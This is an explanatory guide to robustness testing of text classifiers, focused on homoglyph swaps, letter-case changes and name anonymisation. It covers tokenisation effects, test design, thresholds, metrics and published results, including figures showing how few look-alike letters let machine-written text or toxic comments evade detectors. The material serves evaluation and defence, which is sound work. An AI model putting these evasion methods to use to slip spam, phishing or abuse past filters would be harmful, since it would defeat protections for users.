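# Testing and Training Text Classifiers with Look-alike Characters, Changed Letter Case and Anonymised Names

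## The three changes and how a classifier reads them

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category. Mail providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use them to find abusive comments, and some teachers use them to guess whether a student or a language model wrote an essay. A classifier can assign a text to a different category after a change that no reader would think important. Three such changes are easy to make with a program: replacing letters with look-alikes from another script, changing the case of letters, and replacing names with placeholders. A perturbation is a change that is meant to keep a text's correct label the same.

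### From text to label

A classifier built on a modern language model works on tokens rather than directly on letters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The network combines the vectors of all the tokens into a score, say 0.93 for "spam", and the system applies the label if the score is above a threshold.

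The operator chooses the threshold. A low threshold catches more spam (a higher true-positive rate) but also flags more legitimate mail (a higher false-positive rate). The threshold also determines how far a perturbation must lower a spam message's score to get it past the filter. With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.52 gets through after a small drop, while one that scores 0.99 needs a much larger drop.

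### Code points, glyphs and homoglyphs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts, gives each character a unique number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits. The shape a font draws for a character is called a glyph, and characters with different code points can have identical glyphs. For example, most fonts draw the Latin small letter "a" (U+0061) and the Cyrillic small letter "а" (U+0430) identically. Characters that look the same, or very nearly, but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

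Cyrillic has the most look-alikes for English letters, including а, с, е, о, р, х and у for a, c, e, o, p, x and y. The Greek omicron also looks like o. Other look-alikes need no foreign script, such as the digit 1 for a lowercase "l". The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also includes cases where several characters imitate one, such as "cl" for "d", and notes that the same swap can be nearly invisible in one font and obvious in another.

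A program converts code points into bytes when it saves or sends text. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two. In hexadecimal, Latin "a" is 61 and Cyrillic "а" is D0 B0.

### One sentence in four versions

The sentence "Anna sent the parcel on Monday." has 31 characters and, in UTF-8, 31 bytes. The table shows how the three changes affect it. The token column is for a tokeniser that keeps capitals; the exact splits vary between tokenisers.

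| Version | What a reader sees | Bytes at the point of change | What happens to the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sent the parcel on Monday. | The original | "parcel" is 70 61 72 63 65 6C | Common words, mostly one token each |
| Anna sent the pаrcel on Monday. | No difference in most fonts | "pаrcel" is 70 D0 B0 72 63 65 6C | "pаrcel" breaks into several short pieces |
| ANNA SENT THE PARCEL ON MONDAY. | The same words, shouted | "PARCEL" is 50 41 52 43 45 4C | Different tokens throughout, and some words may break up |
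| [NAME] sent the parcel on Monday. | A sentence with its name removed | "Anna", 41 6E 6E 61, becomes 5B 4E 41 4D 45 5D | Ordinary pieces in an unusual combination; the rest stays the same |

How large a change looks on the screen is a poor guide to how much it changes the file. The Cyrillic letter adds one byte and changes one word. Full capitals alter 23 of the 31 bytes, but every character is still an ordinary Latin letter. The placeholder also consists of ordinary characters, but the sequence "[NAME]" may never have occurred in the classifier's training texts, or may have occurred only in texts of one kind. A developer can add the placeholder to the vocabulary as a single token, but the model then has to learn what that token means. Substituting an invented name, such as "Laura" for "Anna", avoids both problems and keeps the sentence natural.

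### Why one letter breaks a word

Tokenisers learn a limited vocabulary from a large sample of text, giving priority to frequent strings. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenisers, at least nine of which use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary is full, so common words end up as single tokens while rare words stay in pieces.

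The tokeniser splits a new text by repeating the joins it has learned. Suppose that it learned to build "parcel" by joining "p" to "a", then "pa" to "r", then "par" to "cel". If the second letter is Cyrillic, the first join fails because "p" is now followed by the byte D0, a pair that the sample will hardly ever have contained. Every later join that depended on "pa" fails as well. The result is something like "p", "а", "r" and "cel", four tokens instead of one. BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, has a tokeniser that searches for the longest matching vocabulary entries instead, but it also splits the altered word into fragments.

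The tokeniser may even split the foreign letter itself. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026), a study of how to fit existing tokenisers to Ukrainian, describes vocabularies with one token for a space plus the byte D0, which begins many Cyrillic letters, and another for the byte B0. A Cyrillic "а" at the start of a word can then become two tokens, neither of which represents a letter.

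The model has a well-trained vector for "parcel" because the word appeared in many of its training sentences, but it has learned almost nothing about "cel" after a stray Cyrillic letter. Such fragments have a different effect on some detectors of AI-generated text, which measure how predictable each token is to a language model. A run of odd fragments is unpredictable, so the text looks less machine-generated.

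Ordinary typing errors break up words in the same way as homoglyphs. When Altıntaş and colleagues misspelled "doctor" as "doctro", the multilingual version of BERT split it into "doc" and "tro", GPT-2 into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2 into "do", "ct" and "ro". A reader would notice the misspelling but not a homoglyph, which looks the same on screen as the letter it replaces.

Sources disagree about whether the altered words become rare or unknown. Some tokenisers have a special "unknown" token for text that their vocabulary cannot represent. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), which tested homoglyphs on a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-generated text, attributes the detector's failures to homoglyphs turning common tokens into "rare or unknown ones". Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, ran texts with homoglyphs through the tokenisers of BERT, RoBERTa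 and DeBERTa and counted the tokens. All three tokenisers produced fragments and no unknown tokens. The number of tokens rose 3.40-fold for BERT, 4.00-fold for RoBERTa and 4.12-fold for DeBERTa.

The count should settle the matter for these three models. RoBERTa's result was almost inevitable, because its tokeniser works on bytes, which can spell any character. Other models do produce unknown tokens. In the tests of Altıntaş and colleagues, multilingual BERT, which cannot fall back on bytes, returned the unknown token for "ineğin", a correctly spelled Turkish word meaning "the cow's". Whether a character leads to an unknown token therefore depends on the tokeniser and on whether its vocabulary covers that character. This also matters for repair, because a model can learn to recognise fragments, which keep some of the word's letters, whereas an unknown token makes every word it replaces look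 the same.

The extra tokens can also reduce how much of a long text a classifier reads. Mady and colleagues' detector reads at most 512 tokens of a text. If homoglyphs quadruple the token count of a long essay, the detector reaches only about a quarter of the words it would otherwise have read.

The clearest evidence that look-alike characters do harm through their encoding rather than their appearance comes from machine translation. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (2021) compared systems that read subword tokens with one that reads an image of the rendered text, replacing up to 100% of the characters that had a visually similar code point. The image-reading system lost almost no performance, while the subword systems broke down. Translation is a different task from classification, but a subword classifier also starts by splitting text into subword tokens.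 *BitAbuse* (2025), which presents a dataset of visually altered phishing messages, applies a similar lesson to restoring the original spelling. One of its methods uses a version of BERT that reads character by character, on the grounds that the subword version copes less well when most tokens contain an altered letter.

Breakage does not always make a model fail. Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen models on simple English multiple-choice questions containing homoglyphs, and the models lost on average only 11% of their original accuracy. A classifier's loss of accuracy has to be measured separately for each task.

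### Cased and uncased models

Capital and small letters have separate code points, so "Parcel" and "parcel" are different strings. An uncased model converts all letters to lower case before the tokeniser splits the text. It therefore produces the same tokens and scores for the original sentence about Anna and its version in capitals, so it always passes a test with capitals. A cased model keeps the capitals. BERT exists in both forms, while RoBERTa and the current DeBERTa are only cased.

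A cased vocabulary has limited space, and differently capitalised forms of a word need separate entries. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2 has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello". Each has its own vector, so the model has to learn from examples that they mean the same. Words in full capitals are rarer in most training text than their ordinary forms, so they are less likely to have their own token. Random mixtures such as "pArCeL" are rarer still, and the tokeniser splits them into pieces for much the same reason that it splits a word with a Cyrillic letter.

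Capitals carry information that an uncased model discards, so an uncased model is not always the safer choice. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (2022) used uncased BERT to judge whether film reviews were favourable and cased BERT to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. A capital helps to show that "Bill" is a person, but it adds little when judging a review. Spam and abuse detection fall somewhere in between, since writing in capitals can be a sign of either. An uncased model also offers no protection against homoglyphs, because lower-casing turns a Cyrillic capital "А" into a Cyrillic small "а", not a Latin one.

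### What each change is for

People use homoglyphs mostly to evade detection. Few people type a Cyrillic letter into an English word by accident, although copying between systems, faulty encoding and two-script keyboards produce some cases. When an English message contains dozens of homoglyphs, someone most likely wanted a program to misread it. The phishing messages in *BitAbuse* are examples. In one, written in a mixture of Latin, Greek and accented letters, the sender claims to have started tracking the victim's internet activities.

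Changes of case have innocent causes far more often than look-alike characters do. People write headlines and angry comments in capitals, leave capitals out on their phones, and copy text from forms that capitalise everything. A classifier therefore has to cope with changes of case even when nobody is trying to fool it. Evaders can also use these changes. RAID, a public benchmark for detectors of AI-generated text, includes swapping capital and small letters among its eleven attacks, alongside homoglyphs.

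People seldom anonymise text to evade a classifier. One reason they do it is to test whether the classifier's verdict depends on a name. If it passes a comment about Anna as harmless but flags the same comment about Mohammed as abuse, it has learned something about names that it should not use. The other reason is privacy. An organisation may have to remove names from its training texts and then run the classifier on texts that still contain them, or the reverse, so the texts in use differ systematically from those in training.

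Anonymisation is also the change most likely to violate the assumption that the correct label stays the same. Removing "Anna" from an ordinary message does not make it spam, but if the task is to decide whether a text discloses personal data, the name is the evidence, so removing it ought to change the label.

Look-alike characters were used to deceive people before researchers tried them on neural classifiers. In December 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, researchers at the Technion in Israel, published "The Homograph Attack", for which they had registered a variant of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters. In 2005 a speaker at a hacker conference showed that browsers would open a false site under what looked like PayPal's address. Spammers, meanwhile, used digits and odd characters to get tell-tale words past filters that looked for exact spellings. Researchers later used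 the method against neural classifiers. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) includes a map of substitutes for the English alphabet, some close (Greek "α" for "a") and some crude ("Я" for "R", "$" for "S"). In the same year, according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Eger and colleagues went beyond hand-made lists by treating each character as a grid of pixels, so that a program could search for the characters that looked most like it. In 2020 Wolff and Wolff tried look-alike characters on detectors of machine-written text, and much of the best recent evidence concerns that task.

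### Altering the test texts or the training texts

A developer can apply any of the three changes to the texts used to test a classifier or to those used to train it. Testing leaves the classifier unchanged. The developer takes texts with known labels, makes altered copies, and compares the classifier's predictions for each original and its copy. A difference shows a weakness that the classifier already has.

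In augmentation, the developer adds altered copies of texts to the training data, each with the label of its original, so that the model learns to treat "pаrcel" and "parcel" the same way. The developer then has to test whether this worked on texts that were not in the training data, preferably with substitutions that were not there either, because a model trained on one list of look-alikes may have learned little beyond that list.

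The benefit of converting look-alikes back to standard letters is easy to confuse with the effect of a mismatch between training and test texts. Mady and colleagues had to withdraw a comparison from an earlier version of their work for this reason. They had meant to measure that benefit, but both detectors had trained on texts that a program had already converted, so the difference between them reflected the mismatch instead. In a later experiment, they varied the training and test texts separately, training detectors on raw or converted texts and scoring each detector on both.

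## Building and scoring a test

A test needs a claim that a result could contradict. A usable claim names the task, the change, how much of the text it affects, the measure, and the largest loss the developer will accept. For example, a developer might claim that when a program swaps 10% of the letters in student essays for Cyrillic look-alikes, the detector's true-positive rate falls by no more than five percentage points, and the detector flags no more than 2% of human essays with the same swaps. "The detector copes with look-alike characters" is too vague because it doesn't specify which characters, how many, or what counts as coping.

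The claim must also state what the classifier should do with the altered text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and directional tests, where it should change in a known way. For example, if a developer adds an insult to a tweet about an airline, the classifier should not rate the tweet as more positive than before. Most tests of homoglyphs, letter case and names are invariance tests. These also work on unlabelled texts, because the developer only compares the predictions for each original and its altered copy.

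### Fixing the threshold

The developer sets the threshold before altering any texts and does not change it afterwards. If the classifier is already in service, the test should use the operator's threshold. Otherwise, the developer can choose a tolerable false-positive rate and work out the threshold from that.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set thresholds for nine detectors of AI-generated text, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. They split 1,440 unaltered human documents from the RAID benchmark in half. On one half, they set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores, the value that only 1% of the documents exceed. They checked the thresholds on the other half. For Binoculars, a detector that compares how two language models rate the same text, the threshold was −0.869, and 6 of the 720 held-out documents (0.8%) scored above it.

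Setting a threshold that flags only one percent of human texts requires many of those texts. One percent of 720 documents is about seven, so a few unusual documents can move the threshold noticeably. With only 100 human documents, the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores.

Some classifiers have no threshold. For example, a classifier that sorts questions into 50 types usually picks the type with the highest score. The developer of such a classifier can skip this step, but will have to rely on accuracy and on how often the prediction changes.

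### Choosing the texts

The test set needs altered texts of every class. If a developer alters only spam, the test shows how much more spam gets through, but not whether the filter now blocks ordinary mail with the same alterations.

Labels need checking even in public datasets. Shill and Nandi also used DetectRL, a second public corpus for testing AI-text detectors, and found that 336 of the 1,008 records labelled "human" in one of its ready-made evaluation sets, a third of them, were machine-written. They used the source records instead. Another safeguard is to use old texts. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, includes a false-positive check on 10,000 web pages collected in April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The detector flagged one of them (0.01%). The study's human documents collected between 2024 and 2026 were less suitable for this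 check because some were probably machine-written.

The mix of texts can matter more than the alteration under test. In Shill and Nandi's data, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.430 on texts from one setting of MPT, an older model. None of the eleven alterations in their RAID test lowered its AUROC by more than 0.181. Text length also affects results. When they cut documents to 50 words, RADAR, a trained detector, caught 74% of machine texts instead of 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. A developer should therefore match the classes for length and subject, and record which models wrote the machine texts.

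### Swapping letters for look-alikes

Each altered copy should carry the same identifier as its original so that the developer can compare the two. It should contain only one type of change so that the developer can tell which change caused a failure. Programs can generate many copies, but some researchers have instead collected alterations that real users wrote.

For homoglyphs, the developer first has to decide which characters the program may swap. Near-identical pairs such as Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" leave the text readable and imitate someone who wants the change to go unnoticed. Cruder substitutes such as "$" for "S" are closer to what many spammers write, but make the text harder to read. A character may be listed as a homoglyph and still be unsuitable. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), which alters exam-style problems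 so that language models misread them, notes that some listed look-alikes of the digit 7 look quite different from it. The study kept only characters that people could read easily and that the language models failed to recognise. A developer testing a classifier should also require that people can read the characters easily, but should not select them because models fail on them, since that would exaggerate the average damage.

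The list of look-alike pairs should cover several letters. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a study of hiding a writer's identity with homoglyphs, notes that using several pairs together has a stronger effect than using one.

The best way to choose what share of letters to swap is to try several. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the RoBERTa-based detector flagged every machine-written text before any characters were swapped. When 5% of the characters were swapped, about 15 per text, 13% of the texts escaped detection. That share rose to 32% at a 10% swap rate and 41% at 20%, then stayed at 41% at 30%. Testing only at 30% would have shown the highest escape rate, but not that a 10% swap rate was enough to produce most of it.

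Testers also have to report whether the percentage of letters swapped is out of all letters or only those with look-alikes. The Russian alphabet has close look-alikes for seven lowercase Latin letters (a, c, e, o, p, x and y), which make up roughly a third of the letters in ordinary English text. If a program uses only these, swapping 10% of all letters means swapping nearly 30% of those with look-alikes. Other Cyrillic alphabets add look-alikes for i, j and s. If the program uses these too, the same 10% is about a fifth of the letters it can swap.

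The tester must also decide where to put the swaps. Random placement is simple, needs no access to the classifier and gives the damage to expect from an average altered text. The alternative is to find the words on which the classifier's decision depends, for example by deleting each word in turn and checking how the score changes, and to alter those. This is closer to what a determined evader would do. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case testing in *NL-Augmenter*, a library of 117 ready-made text alterations, and say that their library measures the average case. Neither result can replace the other, because a classifier that loses two points under random swaps may still miss a message in which someone has altered only the word "password".

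Homoglyphs can make a label wrong in two ways. If the substitutes are too crude or too many, people cannot read the text, and the label "abusive" hardly fits a comment that nobody can read. A swap inside a web address leaves the text readable but changes where the link leads. If a genuine message's link to microsoft.com now leads to some other site, "phishing" may be the correct label. The program should leave web addresses, e-mail addresses and computer code unchanged.

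### Changing the case

Text in all capitals or all lowercase imitates what people write, and a program can produce it without random choices. Random case, as in "pArCeL", is less common in real messages but is a harder test for a cased tokeniser. A milder option is to alter single words. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, picked a word at random and reversed the case of either its first letter or all its letters, so that "octopus" became "OCTOPUS". They allowed one to four alterations per text.

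Whether letter case affects the label depends on the task. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026), a system for detecting conspiracy beliefs in online posts, explicitly assumes that such beliefs do not depend on case, especially on social media. That seems reasonable for conspiracy theories but is less safe for abuse, where full capitals may help make a message threatening and readers may take randomly mixed case as mockery.

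Lower-casing also merges words that only a capital keeps apart, such as "US" and "us" or "Polish" and "polish". In "they attacked us soldiers", for example, the soldiers may be American or may include the speaker. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) describes a lower-cased customer review that mentioned importing cables "from the us and china". A word-replacement program turned "china" into "porcelain", and the two versions were rated 5 on a scale from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). A person could still have understood the lower-cased review, so lower-casing alone had not spoiled the label, but it had removed the capital letter, a clue that the program needed. Developers who combine case changes with automatic name replacement should therefore replace the names first.

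### Replacing the names

A program can delete a name or replace it with a placeholder or an invented name. Deletion is the simplest method and leaves no trace of the person, but it breaks sentences and, in a story with two people, can hide who did what. Typed placeholders keep some of that information. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a system for detecting polarising posts in several languages, uses [EMAIL], [USER] and [PHONE], so the classifier can still distinguish a telephone number from a person. Placeholders are the right choice if the classifier will receive texts with placeholders in daily use, but invented names are better for testing whether particular names affect its output.

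When a program replaces names with invented ones, it has to give the same person the same new name throughout the text, and the pronouns have to fit. The developer should choose names that suit what the test is meant to measure. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a platform for comparing language models, replaced names with others statistically typical of another race or ethnicity, such as "James" with "Jamal", to measure unequal treatment. To measure the effect of anonymisation alone, a developer would swap names within the same group.

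The correct label often depends on the names in a text. "Angela Merkel was chancellor of Germany" is true, but the same sentence with an invented name is false, so a test of a misinformation classifier cannot treat the two as equivalent. Ribeiro and colleagues show that replacing names can preserve or reverse a label when the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. If a program replaces Hillary Clinton with Nicole Perez in both questions, the label stays the same. If it replaces Donald Trump with John Green in only one of two matching questions, the correct label becomes "different". The developer can keep pairs whose label changes, but they belong in a directional test.

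The hate speech dataset that Ma and colleagues used had no rule for labelling abuse against groups such as men or white people as either hateful or harmless. Their program created comments of this kind when it swapped the groups, so they warn that the measured sensitivity may be too high.

Tonni and colleagues offer some evidence that readers find altered names particularly disruptive. They asked people to compare 1,800 customer reviews with altered versions. The average difference rating was 2.82 out of 5, but 3.12 for the 100 reviews with an altered name of a person, place or organisation. Of three suspected oddities, only altered names had a statistically significant link to the ratings. However, a program chose the replacements to fool a classifier, and "porcelain" for "china" is a worse replacement than "Laura" for "Anna". The result is a reason to check name changes by hand, but only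 weak evidence of how readers would judge careful ones.

### Checking the labels

Before scoring a classifier, the developer should ask people to label a sample of the altered texts, especially when the changes could alter meaning. Moradi and Samwald showed twenty participants altered texts next to their originals. The researchers expected some types of change, including all the character-level ones, to be harmless, and participants judged 94% of those texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. When words were deleted, replaced with synonyms or reordered, or negations were added or removed, participants judged only 39% of the texts still meaningful and consistent with the original label. They judged that another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and that 49% no longer made sense.

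The 94% is probably somewhat too high, because a garbled copy is easier to understand for anyone who has just read the original. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used a stricter method with 378 participants. Each labelled a mix of five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, and never saw both versions of the same review. They chose the correct label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts.

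The originals are essential to this comparison because people mislabelled 11% of them too. The changes therefore account for only about 17 points of the 28% error rate on the altered texts. Results also varied widely among the nine programs, from 87.5% correct labels for the mildest to 55.4% for the two worst, where guessing would give 50%. All nine programs replaced whole words, so the figures do not apply to homoglyphs or letter case, but the same method can be used to test those changes. For homoglyphs, the participants should see the text in the font and on the kind of screen that real readers use.

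If a copy fails the check, the developer can correct its label or remove both the copy and its original, so that the two sets still contain the same texts. Moradi and Samwald's three annotators needed about a minute to check each text, and for the riskiest changes they stopped when they had 200 usable texts for each dataset. A practical compromise is to check a few hundred copies for each type of change, starting with the changes most likely to go wrong. Dhole and colleagues' library helps identify these, because its contributors can tag an alteration as "possible-meaning-alteration".

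### The measures

The developer runs every original and every copy through the same classifier and keeps both the scores and the labels. In the table, target texts are those the classifier should flag, such as spam or machine-written essays.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Flagged target texts ÷ all target texts |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Flagged non-target texts ÷ all non-target texts |
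| TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at the threshold that 1% of unaltered non-target texts exceed |
| AUROC | (Pairs in which the target text scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one target and one non-target text |
| Share of unchanged predictions | Originals whose copy receives the same label ÷ all originals |
| Attack success rate | Target texts flagged before the change but not after it ÷ target texts flagged before it |

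TPR at a fixed FPR describes what an operator would experience. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it can move in the opposite direction from TPR at a fixed FPR. When Shill and Nandi ran machine texts through the paraphrasing program DIPPER, the AUROC of the detector Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of machine texts it caught at a 1% FPR fell from 74% to 68%. AUROC counts all pairs of a human text and a machine text equally, including those in which both score far below the threshold, so it can rise when the detector orders low-scoring texts better, even if fewer machine texts reach the threshold.

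Stability, the share of predictions that stay the same, is only worth reporting together with accuracy, because it doesn't measure whether the predictions were right. Ma and colleagues included a dummy classifier that always gave the most common label. It scored a perfect 100 for stability under altered names and spelling, since nothing could change its answer. On the sentiment task, the dummy ranked above FastText, an older classifier, in the platform's overall ranking, although FastText did much better at the task itself (53 versus 36 out of 100).

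Accuracy can also stay the same when individual predictions change. Suppose an alteration turns five correct predictions out of 100 into wrong ones and five wrong ones into correct ones. The share of unchanged predictions is then only 90%, and ten people have received a different verdict because of something that should not matter. Ribeiro and colleagues report the failure rate, the share of predictions that change, which would be 10% here.

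Attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Tonni and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a man or a woman had written a review. It classified 4,095 of 5,000 reviews correctly, and a program that replaces words then made it misclassify 3,426 of those 4,095. The success rate is 84% if divided by the 4,095 reviews and 69% if divided by all 5,000. Dividing by 4,095 is better because an attack can't cause an error on a review the classifier already gets wrong.

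An altered text that no longer fits its original label should not count as a success either. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined programs that replace words to fool classifiers. They found that many replacements changed the meaning and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the programs' limits until human judges accepted the results, the success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points, which means most of the classifiers' apparent weakness had come from texts whose meaning had changed.

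### Altering both classes

Many tests of AI-text detectors alter only the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. *IdeaLens*, a recent example, compares clean and altered texts but gives detection rates only for model-written documents. Its detection rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points after the alterations. The comparison does not show how many human documents the detector would flag if they were altered in the same way.

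Shill and Nandi call this one-sided evaluation. In their two-sided version, a program applies every alteration to the human texts as well. If H stands for the human texts, M for the machine texts, S for the detector's score and the subscript a for an alteration, the two versions of AUROC are:

One-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

Two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

They also count how many altered human texts score above the threshold that they fixed on unaltered ones.

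Their result for Fast-DetectGPT shows the difference this makes. The detector classifies a text by how much less probable slightly reworded versions of it are under a language model. They used GPT-2 as the language model and tested 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. Their rates for homoglyphs work out as follows.

| | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct | AUROC |
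|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text altered | 380 | 10 | 97% | 0.72 |
| Only machine texts altered | 610 | 10 | 98% | 0.96 |
| Both altered | 610 | 700 | 47% | 0.45 |

Homoglyphs make the detector more likely to flag human and machine texts alike, so a developer who looked only at the middle row, where just the machine texts contain them, would wrongly conclude that they help the detector. In that row, it catches 230 more machine texts without flagging any more human ones. Out of the million possible pairs of a human and a machine text, it ranks about 960,000 correctly, up from about 720,000. When both classes contain homoglyphs, the detector wrongly flags 700 human texts, which is more than the number of machine texts it catches, and ranks only about 450,000 pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the 500,000 expected by chance.

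Shill and Nandi measure how far an alteration moves each class by averaging the change in score between each original and its altered copy, then dividing by the gap between the average scores of unaltered machine and human texts. A shift of 1 equals that whole gap. In one case, inserting invisible "zero-width" characters moved the human texts 2.3 units towards "machine" and the machine texts 1.4 units in the same direction. The gap between the averages shrank from 1 to 1 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.1. Nearly all the texts then looked machine-written, and the scores barely distinguished the two classes.

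The same pattern appeared throughout the study. Across the two corpora, one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. When the human texts were altered in the same way, none of those 31 was still a significant gain, and 93 of the 162 combinations showed significant losses. In the worst cases, two simple detectors flagged all 1,440 human documents in DetectRL after zero-width characters were inserted. Using a better language model did not prevent these errors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of RAID's human texts with zero-width characters when it ran on GPT-Neo, and 99.9% when it ran on the larger Falcon models that its developers recommend, although the Falcon version did better on unaltered text.

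Six of the nine detectors, however, flagged no more than 1% of RAID's human texts with homoglyphs, and most of the milder alterations, including changes of case, hardly affected the false-positive rate. Homoglyphs made those six detectors worse at telling human from machine-generated text, but caused few or no false positives. All the texts were in English and dated from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may give different figures.

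There is also an argument for the one-sided test. Homoglyphs are rare in honest English essays, so a detector in use will mostly receive altered machine texts and unaltered human ones, which is the mixture in the middle row. On this view, the 700 false accusations are hypothetical. Shill and Nandi reply, in effect, that people alter their own texts all the time, through grammar correction, formatting and invisible characters. Their reply works well for zero-width characters, which copying from a web page can introduce, but less well for homoglyphs.

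Even so, only the two-sided figures show whether the detector is reacting to homoglyphs rather than to who wrote the text. If it flags 70% of human texts that contain homoglyphs, it is reacting largely to the homoglyphs and hardly at all to authorship. An operator could catch texts with mixed alphabets more reliably with a simple rule, and could then treat a flag as a reason for a closer look, without accusing anyone of using a language model. It is sensible to report both sets of figures, the one-sided ones to estimate what happens when only evaders alter their texts, and the two-sided ones to show whether the classifier can still tell human from machine text.

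### Reporting the results, and common errors

A test report should give the true-positive and false-positive rates before and after each type and amount of change, with margins of error. It should also state the threshold, the list of swapped characters, the lengths and sources of the texts, and whether the system cleaned its input first, because cleaning can completely undo some changes.

One common error is to refit the threshold for each condition. Shill and Nandi criticise DetectRL for choosing a new threshold on each altered test set to maximise the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the Fast-DetectGPT example, a developer who reset the threshold on the altered human texts to allow 1% false positives would report 10 false accusations instead of 700. An operator could not do this in practice, because they would have to know in advance which incoming texts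 someone had altered.

Averaging over different types of change can hide both damage and apparent gains. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 detected 38% of unaltered machine texts, 61% of those with homoglyphs and none of those with zero-width characters. The average for the two alterations is about 31%, which looks like a modest loss, although one alteration raised detection and the other eliminated it. The problem also arises with ordinary errors. When Moradi and Samwald tested BERT on sorting questions by type, its score fell by an average of 15.8 points across seven character-level changes, but the losses ranged from 11.6 points for repeated letters to 32 for common misspellings.

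Developers also tend to use too few random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. With one seed, the program swaps one set of letters, and another seed might change more of the words that affect the classification. If the test compares classifiers that the developer has trained, the training is also partly random. Moradi and Samwald trained each model five times, found no statistically significant differences and reported only the first run. Other developers still need to repeat the training, because Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the seed led to substantially different results.

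A margin of error covers only the randomness that the developer has varied. Shill and Nandi drew 1,000 random resamples of their texts and recalculated the threshold on the unaltered human texts each time. One detector flagged 98% of human texts with zero-width characters, with a range of 87% to 100% across the resamples. The resamples reused the same altered copies, so this range reflects which texts were chosen but not where the characters were inserted. To include variation in placement, a developer has to make several altered copies of each text with different random seeds and report how much the results vary between them.

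## What look-alike characters do to accuracy

Homoglyphs can make one classifier useless and hardly affect another. Detectors of AI-generated text have had the largest measured losses in accuracy, while models that judge what a text means have usually lost less.

### The first large losses

Wolff and Wolff (2020), in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, tested OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector on 5,000 texts written by the language model GPT-2. The detector flagged 97.44% of them as machine-written. After a program replaced every "e" and "a" with a Cyrillic look-alike, it flagged 0.26%, or about 13 texts.

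Much smaller changes caused most of this damage. When the program replaced only 1.5% of the characters in each text, the true-positive rate fell to 13.57% for "e" and "a" together, 20.40% for "a" alone, 36.94% for "c" and 42.25% for "p". The number of swaps was the same each time, so the choice of letter mattered. Wolff and Wolff don't explain why replacing vowels lowered the rate more. A likely reason is that "e" and "a" occur in very common words such as "the" and "and".

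Even without foreign letters, common misspellings in 5% of the words cut the detector's true-positive rate to 22.68%. A second detector, GROVER, labelled 19 of 20 texts as machine-written before the homoglyph swaps and 4 of 20 after them. Wolff and Wolff altered only machine-written texts, so their figures don't show how these changes affect the detection of human-written ones.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues measured how few changes were needed to mislead a classifier when a program chose them by trial and error, keeping those that lowered the classifier's score most. They allowed at most five changes per sentence. On 250 sentences labelled as toxic, homoglyphs and two other kinds of hidden change reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokeniser discards them. Google's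 Perspective, a moderation service in commercial use, was also vulnerable in a test on 50 sentences.

The same method worked on other classification tasks. A single change per text sharply lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that predicted whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With five changes, the program could make the model give a chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases, compared with about 33% when it changed nothing. For a model that sorted texts by six emotions, the figure was up to 79.2%. These results are for the most effective of four kinds of change, so homoglyphs alone may have had less effect. They are also worst cases, whereas Wolff and Wolff placed their swaps at random.

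### How the loss grows with the share of letters

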